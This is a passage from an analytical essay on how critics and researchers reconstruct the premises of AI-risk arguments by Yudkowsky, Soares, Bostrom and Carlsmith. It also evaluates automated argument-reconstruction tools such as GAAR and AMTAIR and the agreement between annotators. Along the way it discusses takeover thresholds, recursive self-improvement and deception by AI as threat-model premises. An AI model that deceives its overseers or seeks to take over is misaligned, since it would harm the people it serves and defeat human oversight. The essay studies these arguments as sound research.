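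MIRI did abandon two other premises, though this is not the change its critics usually describe. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at science in general. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder" than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger also said that he had wrongly assumed in an early essay, "The genie knows but doesn't care", that people could give an AGI a hand-written utility function.

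Part of the dispute was over vocabulary. In 2024, Barnett described one of Yudkowsky's 2007 parables as being about "outer alignment" (choosing the right objective, as opposed to getting an AI to adopt it). Yudkowsky objected that someone else had invented the term years later and that it didn't match how he divided the problem. Barnett said he was only using it as a description. An analyst can avoid this kind of dispute by stating the premise in words that were available in 2007.

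A year later, Barnett stood by the content of his post but called its language careless. He restated his point as the claim that people on LessWrong around 2015 commonly believed an AI would follow a flawed goal literally and to the extreme. This claim is easier to support, partly because a belief can be common in a community even if three particular members never held it.

### Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It*

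In 2019 the question was whether writers had dropped the sudden jump. Several reviewers of the 2025 book suspected that its authors had kept it without saying so. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects their comments. "FOOM" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself into a superintelligence. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that Yudkowsky had once considered a leap lasting "days or seconds". He complained that the book goes straight from current models to strong superintelligence, skipping the period in which people could use AIs to help align their successors. The blogger Scott Alexander thought the authors still imagined a single AI going "from zero to scary" before anyone noticed, and admitted he didn't understand why. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, thought the book implied a sharp threshold when it described the central difficulty as "navigating the gap between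 before and after".

These reviewers join Clara Collier in claiming continuity, whereas Yudkowsky denies that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff. Both sides may be partly right, because gradual progress can still cross a threshold. A reader compared the problem to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after cold rubber seals failed to hold back hot gas. The temperature can fall slowly and still reach a point at which the seal fails. AI might likewise improve a little every month, and there would still be a first month in which it could take over.

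The jump in *Superintelligence* and the threshold in the 2025 book therefore play the same role in the two arguments, but they are different claims, and evidence of steady progress counts only against the jump. Steady progress does, however, give people a long series of weaker systems to practise on, so Yudkowsky and Soares also need the premise that what people learn from these won't carry over to systems past the threshold. MacAskill quotes Christiano, who agrees that people must succeed on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it.

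MIRI's *The Problem* still describes recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AIs get better at improving themselves, and credits I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion". MIRI writes that self-improvement "can" create this loop, so the passage is evidence that the idea survives but not that the argument depends on it.

The argument has also changed in a way these reviewers don't mention. In Soares's 2015 abstract, the machine acts as programmed, and the danger is that people program the wrong thing. In the 2025 book, builders grow an AI by training and can't choose the goals it ends up with. Knowing how to write a perfect specification would solve much of the problem in the abstract but little of the problem in the book.

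### Lakatos's hard core

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, argued around 1970 that scientists work in research programmes. Each programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members have decided not to give up, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. In the nineteenth century, for example, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. They calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and found Neptune.

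Whether a claim belongs to the hard core depends on how people respond to evidence against it, so a table of which texts contain the claim can't show that it belongs there. The comparison with natural selection appears in Soares's 2015 paper, Yudkowsky's 2022 list and the 2025 book, but if biologists showed that the comparison was hopeless, MIRI could fall back on its example of an AI that learns to paint a barn, which doesn't mention evolution.

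A premise can also belong to the hard core without appearing in every text, because people seldom repeat what everyone around them accepts. Yudkowsky mentions orthogonality only in the preamble to his list, and the premise set for the 2025 book omits it. Yet he has defended it for years, and he probably couldn't give it up without changing the rest of his argument. Lakatos thought that a hard core develops slowly, by trial and error, so it may also be missing from a programme's earliest texts.

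GPT-4 posed a problem like the one Uranus posed, on a smaller scale. Yudkowsky and Bensinger gave up their expectation about when AI would master language but kept the claim that it is hard to make an AI care about the right things, which suggests that this claim is in the core. The passage about contraceptives shows that MIRI was already making the claim in 2015, which counts against a critic's suspicion that they decided what was in the core only after GPT-4 appeared.

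Protecting a core is not automatically dishonest, since the astronomers did it too. Lakatos judged a programme by whether its revisions led to new predictions that came true, as the search for Neptune did. When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares described a model trained only on data up to 1990 and asked what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to invent the indirect methods that alignment researchers have since proposed, such as having the machine work out what people would want after careful thought. He called this only a tangential test, and a success would not bear on the claim about caring. A better test would be a prediction about when AIs that give good moral answers will act against those answers.

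Lakatos's distinction also makes the 2019 dispute more precise. Carlsmith gave up the sudden jump but kept worrying, so the jump was never in his core. Anyone who stopped worrying after losing faith in the jump had treated it as essential. Ngo warned about the case in which a person would give up anything except the conclusion that AI is dangerous. Adamczewski had suggested finding out which arguments were crucial for which people, and those people could still be asked what evidence would make them stop worrying.

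## Whether different reconstructors get the same result

Piper, Kraus, and Barrett and colleagues each restated *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but only two claims clearly appear in all three versions. The book may be vague, or some of the critics may have misread it. The critics also had different purposes and no common rules, which could explain the differences without anyone being wrong. To find out, someone would have to give several people the same text and instructions, then compare the premises they wrote.

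If two reconstructors' premises matched, the result would not depend much on who did the work, but it could still be wrong. Two students who prepared by reading Betz's handout on *Superintelligence*, in which instrumental convergence covers "all superintelligent systems", might both write "all" and so misreport Bostrom. Two longtime LessWrong readers might both add the orthogonality thesis to a text that doesn't need it. Readers can also agree because they write premises too vague to disagree about, such as "AI could be dangerous".

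Reconstructors can disagree without any of them having made a mistake. If one reader takes Bostrom's "could easily" as a mild warning and another takes it as a forecast, the phrase may allow both readings.

Small error rates matter more when several texts are involved. Suppose a claim is in all four main texts, and a reader has a 90% chance of spotting it in each. If the misses are independent, the reader will find it in all four only 66% of the time, so about a third of such claims will seem to be missing from at least one text. A reader who expects to find the claim everywhere makes the opposite error and reports it even in texts where it is absent.

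### How often people agree

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that draws diagrams of arguments. Two annotators independently scored its diagrams from 1 to 3. The arguments came from a textbook and averaged only 332 characters, or three or four sentences.

| What the annotators judged | Average mark | Gave the same mark | Expected by chance |
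|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the program supplied the right missing premises | 2.86 | 95% | 76% |
| Whether it separated jointly needed premises from independent ones | 2.85 | 80% | 75% |
| Whether it avoided adding anything unsupported | 2.92 | 88% | 85% |
| Whether it included all the main claims | 2.96 | 97% | 92% |

The last column is a rough calculation that the study does not report. It assumes that both annotators scored without looking at the diagrams, using only 2s and 3s in the same proportions. With an average of 2.85, each would give a 3 about 85% of the time, so they would match in 0.85² + 0.15², or roughly 75%, of cases. Their 80% agreement on how premises join is therefore weak evidence that they saw the same structure. On missing premises, they agreed much more often than chance.

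Pirozelli and colleagues did not report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, because it is unreliable when nearly all the marks are the same. That is a fair reason, but the raw percentages are also hard to interpret in that case.

The annotators were also judging a diagram they were given, just as the doctoral students checked existing podcast premises for Koçak and colleagues, so two people could both approve a missing premise that neither would have written.

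Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, studied whether criticisms in reviews of AI conference papers were factually correct. In an early trial, the annotators' ratings diverged when a criticism mixed true and false premises or relied on a false premise that the reviewer hadn't stated. For example, a reviewer might correctly say that a method takes a week to run and conclude that it is impractical. An annotator who checks only the running time will mark the criticism as correct, while another may notice the unstated premise that no practical method takes a week, judge it false, and mark the criticism as wrong.

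Ryu and colleagues thought the annotators were giving different weights to the underlying premises without saying so, so they had a program list the premises before people rated each one. This made the task clearer, but the annotators no longer had to find the missing premises themselves.

People may agree about a whole argument while dividing it differently. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) had experts rate objections to short philosophical and political texts. Four experts rated an objection to approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. Their overall scores ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35 out of 1, but their scores for its strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94. One expert may treat an objection as strong but minor, and another as weaker but more central. Cooper and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying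 strength by centrality instead of using either score alone. This is one example out of 951 rated objections, but two people reconstructing a book could similarly understand it in the same way and still produce premise sets with few premises in common.

### A program that writes and checks premises

In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026), Ryu, Chu and colleagues, including Betz, automated most of what an analyst does by hand. Their program, GAAR, works in a loop.

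1. A language model looks for fallacies. If an argument contains a formal error in logic, the program skips the validity check, since a faithful version should be invalid.
2. The model drafts the premises and conclusion, including implicit premises. Its instructions contain patterns for different types of argument, such as analogies and generalisations.
3. The model translates the draft into first-order logic, a notation with symbols for things, their properties and words like "all" and "if".
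4. A solver, which is a conventional program and not a language model, checks whether the premises entail the conclusion. If they don't, the model has to write another draft. If they do, the solver deletes any premise that no proof of the conclusion uses.
5. The model translates the formulas back into English, which makes the logical connections clearer.
6. A language model acting as judge checks accuracy, completeness and parsimony. A draft is accurate if it doesn't distort the premises or conclusion, complete if nothing essential is missing, and parsimonious if it contains nothing unnecessary. If it fails on any of these, the model revises it using the judge's comments.

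In the authors' worked example, somebody argues that we should allow abortion because people allow contraception, and abortion is in effect no different, since it also prevents the development of a potential human being. The person adds that the analogy is even closer for the morning-after pill.

The first draft was valid. One of its premises was that if people allow one practice that stops a potential human being from developing, they should allow any other. The judge objected that this would also apply to abstinence, which the arguer didn't have in mind. The translation into logic also didn't clearly distinguish "we allow abortion" from "we should allow abortion". The second draft fixed both faults by mentioning only contraception and abortion and keeping "should" in the conclusion, and the judge accepted it.

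The accepted version is more faithful, but its main added premise is close to the bare conditional, which Brun and Betz treat as only a first candidate. As a result, a critic can no longer test that premise on other practices.

The morning-after pill example also disappeared. The solver deleted it from the first draft because the proof didn't need it, and the second draft left it out, though the judge still called that draft complete. But the example was part of the author's argument even if the proof didn't need it, because it offered a closer analogy that might persuade somebody who saw little similarity between abortion and ordinary contraception.

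### Why 100% validity does not show faithfulness

Ryu and colleagues tested GAAR against their 2025 program, designed for conference reviews, and against language models prompted to reconstruct each argument. A judge compared the reconstructions in pairs and chose the more faithful one in each pair. A method as faithful as GAAR would win about 50% of these comparisons.

| Method | Valid reconstructions | Comparisons won against GAAR, without ties |
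|---|---|---|
| GAAR | 100% | – |
| The 2025 program | 100% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning | 59.2% | 44.6% |

The validity score is perfect largely because the program sends invalid drafts back. For arguments that aren't deductive, the model can also add the premise that if the other premises are true, the conclusion is true. This would make any argument valid, even one whose original premises are irrelevant to its conclusion.

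The table shows that a method can do well on validity or faithfulness without doing well on the other. The 2025 program's arguments were always valid, but the judge preferred GAAR's version nearly four times out of five. GPT-5.2 produced an invalid argument about a fifth of the time, yet the judge found its versions almost as faithful as GAAR's. Some of its invalid versions may have kept gaps that were in the original text, but we can't tell from the score alone.

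People had earlier rated the 2025 program's reconstructions of conference reviews 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness on average. It did badly on the more varied arguments partly because it turned generalisations from evidence into strict deductions. A good score in one genre may not carry over to another, so a program that reconstructs the Carlsmith report well might still do badly on Yudkowsky's list.

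Another problem is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran GAAR, decided when its drafts were good enough, and then judged the comparisons. In Ryu and colleagues' check of its work, a human expert accepted 207 of 209 translations into logic and agreed with 89.5% of the sampled comparisons. This supports the judgments about which version was better, but both versions in a pair could still misrepresent the author. With about one judgment in ten wrong, the difference between 48.8% and 50% also means very little.

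Ryu and colleagues also ran GAAR on 3,175 arguments to create training data for other models. GPT models had written 57% of the arguments. The texts averaged 269 words and 8.15 premises, and about 41% of the premises were implicit. Koçak and colleagues' podcast study implies a share of at most 26%. Podcast guests may leave less unsaid, but GAAR also needs extra premises to pass the solver. Its share therefore partly reflects the method and shouldn't be quoted as a fact about how people argue.

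At about 60,000 words, *If Anyone Builds It* is more than 200 times as long as the average text in the collection. With the same number of premises per word, it would have about 1,800. That estimate is probably too high, because longer texts contain more repetition and illustration. The newspaper columns in the collection were nearly five times as long as the arguments from a 2010 debating handbook but had only 40% more premises. Still, someone would have to choose which of several hundred claims to include in a premise set of eight or ten lines. Results for texts of 269 words don't show whether a program, or two people, would make the same selection.

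### Textbook arguments and longer essays

Pirozelli and colleagues compared their program's diagrams with the textbook author's. The program found the right main conclusion in 92.5% of the arguments. It got 80.57% of the links between claims right, excluding arguments in which fewer than two of its claims matched the textbook's.

The program was worse at identifying individual claims, finding about 73% of those in the textbook. It often merged two sentences that the textbook's author had kept apart, and Pirozelli and colleagues accepted that both treatments could be valid. Some of these apparent errors were therefore differences in granularity. The textbook diagram is one trained reader's analysis, and another might have divided the argument as the program did.

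The program did much worse on longer student essays. The usual score for this task, out of 100, combines the share of the program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The program scored 33 for identifying claims and less than 1 for linking them. A claim counted only if the program marked exactly the same words as the human annotators. This strict rule explains only part of the poor result, because the program scored only 23 for the links even when Pirozelli and colleagues supplied the correct claims.

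The program's output also varied considerably between runs. Pirozelli and colleagues suggest generating several diagrams and choosing the most coherent. This may be sensible for somebody who needs one good diagram, but in a comparison of texts it would favor charitable readings and hide the places where a text allows several. An analyst should keep all the runs and look at where they differ. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but even a better model can't find a single right reading of an ambiguous text.

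### Meyer's network for the Carlsmith report

Valentin Meyer's master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), tried automated reconstruction on one of the four main texts. It describes a system called AMTAIR that turns writing about AI risk into a Bayesian network, which has a box for each claim or event and arrows showing what influences what. Each box has probabilities that depend on the boxes whose arrows lead to it.

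AMTAIR is meant to extract the boxes and arrows first and the probabilities second, so that a person can check the structure before adding numbers. Meyer's chapter on the system, *AMTAIR*, reports 23 boxes and 29 arrows for the Carlsmith report. Carlsmith's six premises became boxes such as competition between developers, deception by AI and early warnings from weaker systems. Filling in the probabilities meant answering more than 100 questions, although Carlsmith assigned only six credences to his main list.

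The numbers contain at least one serious mistake. In the excerpt that Meyer prints, human disempowerment has a probability of 20.8% and leads to existential catastrophe 95% of the time, and there is no catastrophe without it. Those figures imply a 19.8% chance of catastrophe, but the excerpt gives 5%. Carlsmith's own probability for disempowerment was 5.4%. The 20.8% is the product of his first three credences, so it was probably entered in the wrong box.

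It is also unclear how much of the network the program produced. In the notebook printed with the thesis, the extraction step stops with an error because a component for reading PDF files is missing. The Carlsmith structure that appears a few pages later can't be the output of that run, though Meyer may have obtained it in another.

To check the method, Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer made their own extractions by hand. Valentin Meyer says in the acknowledgments that they worked on both the Carlsmith report and a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen about how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. His detailed account of their work covers only the Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen paper. An appendix, *The Validation Frontier*, gives figures for their agreement.

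| Figure in the thesis | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly 85% | Overlap in the main causal relationships, between the two people | Comparison by hand, with no calculation |
| About 70% | Overlap in the boxes, allowing for different names | Comparison by hand, with no calculation |
| About 0.6 | Correlation between their probabilities | No list of the paired estimates |
| 0.75–0.80 | The program's structural accuracy on well-organised arguments | No description of a test that produced it |
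| 70–80% | Structural accuracy that would make the program useful | A target |

The first three figures are approximate at best. Readers cannot recalculate the 70% or the 85% from the two extractions printed in another appendix, *Bucknall Case Study*, because the two are almost word for word the same. Fourteen of their 15 box labels are identical, and the other differs by what looks like a spelling mistake ("cooperation" for "corporation"). Two people working independently would be very unlikely to write the same descriptions in the same order. Meyer also says that one of them used the label "Corporate_Power", which appears in neither version. Perhaps the appendix contains one extraction twice.

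The claims about the program's accuracy also need care. In the main chapter, Meyer writes that assessments "would likely reveal" certain strengths and calls comprehensive validation future work. In the last chapter, *Conclusion*, he presents agreement between experts as an empirical finding but bases it on "theoretical analysis". The abstract more cautiously describes the validation as preliminary.

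The two people reportedly agreed much more about what influences what than about probabilities, where some estimates differed by as much as 30 percentage points. That pattern is still believable, because words like "may" and "probably" allow estimates that far apart. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen discuss their causal pathways explicitly, so even a reliable 85% for their paper would be a poor guide to a text as loosely organised as *AGI Ruin*.

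Meyer anticipates the objection that different teams could build different systems and get incompatible results. In the chapter *Discussion*, he answers that if reasonable systems diverge dramatically, this shows that the source is ambiguous, which is useful to know. But the results could also diverge because the teams gave their models different instructions about how finely to divide a claim.

His own example shows the difficulty. He imagines two experts reading a passage that says advanced AI will probably seek resources and self-preservation, which could be catastrophic without careful alignment. One expert draws three boxes in a chain, and the other draws five boxes, including a separate one for alignment failure. Both versions are reasonable, but a historian using the three-box version might conclude that the author had no distinct premise about alignment, and that a later author added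 one.

### Safeguards

Reconstructors can avoid most of these differences by agreeing on written rules before they code the texts. The rules should cover what counts as part of the text, how finely to divide claims (the granularity), how to treat unstated claims, and when two claims match. They can test and revise these rules on a text outside the comparison, such as Good's paragraph. After that, they should keep the rules fixed or report any change and its effect. Otherwise, an analyst who expects claims to persist can keep adjusting the granularity until the claims match.

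Several people should then reconstruct each text without seeing one another's work or any existing summary of the text. They should include people who disagree about AI risk, since people with the same opinions can make the same mistakes. Running one model ten times shows how stable its output is, but the ten reconstructions aren't independent. Using different models is somewhat better, though their training data may include the same summaries of Bostrom.

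Some of Cooper and colleagues' practices are worth copying. They wrote a detailed rubric and usually hid the source of an objection from the person rating it. When ratings differed widely, the experts discussed them and could add a revised rating, but the original stayed in the record. Anyone comparing books could similarly remove names and dates from passages before asking whether they make the same claim. But Cooper and colleagues admit that a model's writing was often easy to recognise, and a passage about Sable would also give away the 2025 book. The analyst should report how far people agreed before any discussion, because agreement afterwards may only mean that one person persuaded the others.

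Even this careful project relied heavily on one person. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 objections, and there were only 1,458 ratings in total. If several people don't have time to reconstruct every text in full, they can at least all reconstruct the passages on which the conclusion about persistence depends.

Every stated premise needs a quotation and a page number. For an implicit premise, the record should identify the step in the argument that needs it and any other evidence that the author held it. Recording this evidence is the best protection against two people agreeing on something false. If both students had copied Bostrom's words next to their premise, they might have noticed that "a wide range" had become "all". When a premise seems absent, the record should list which parts of the text the reconstructor searched.

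Living authors should have a chance to correct their premise sets, preferably before they see the comparison. An author who knows that one wording will make them look inconsistent has a reason to prefer another. Their corrections belong in a separate, dated column.

The analyst should report each reader's results under at least a loose and a strict matching rule. In the worked example with five claims, changing the rule removed at least two of them. If two readers of the same texts differ by only one claim, adding readers would do little to settle the comparison, and explaining which rule suits the question would help more.
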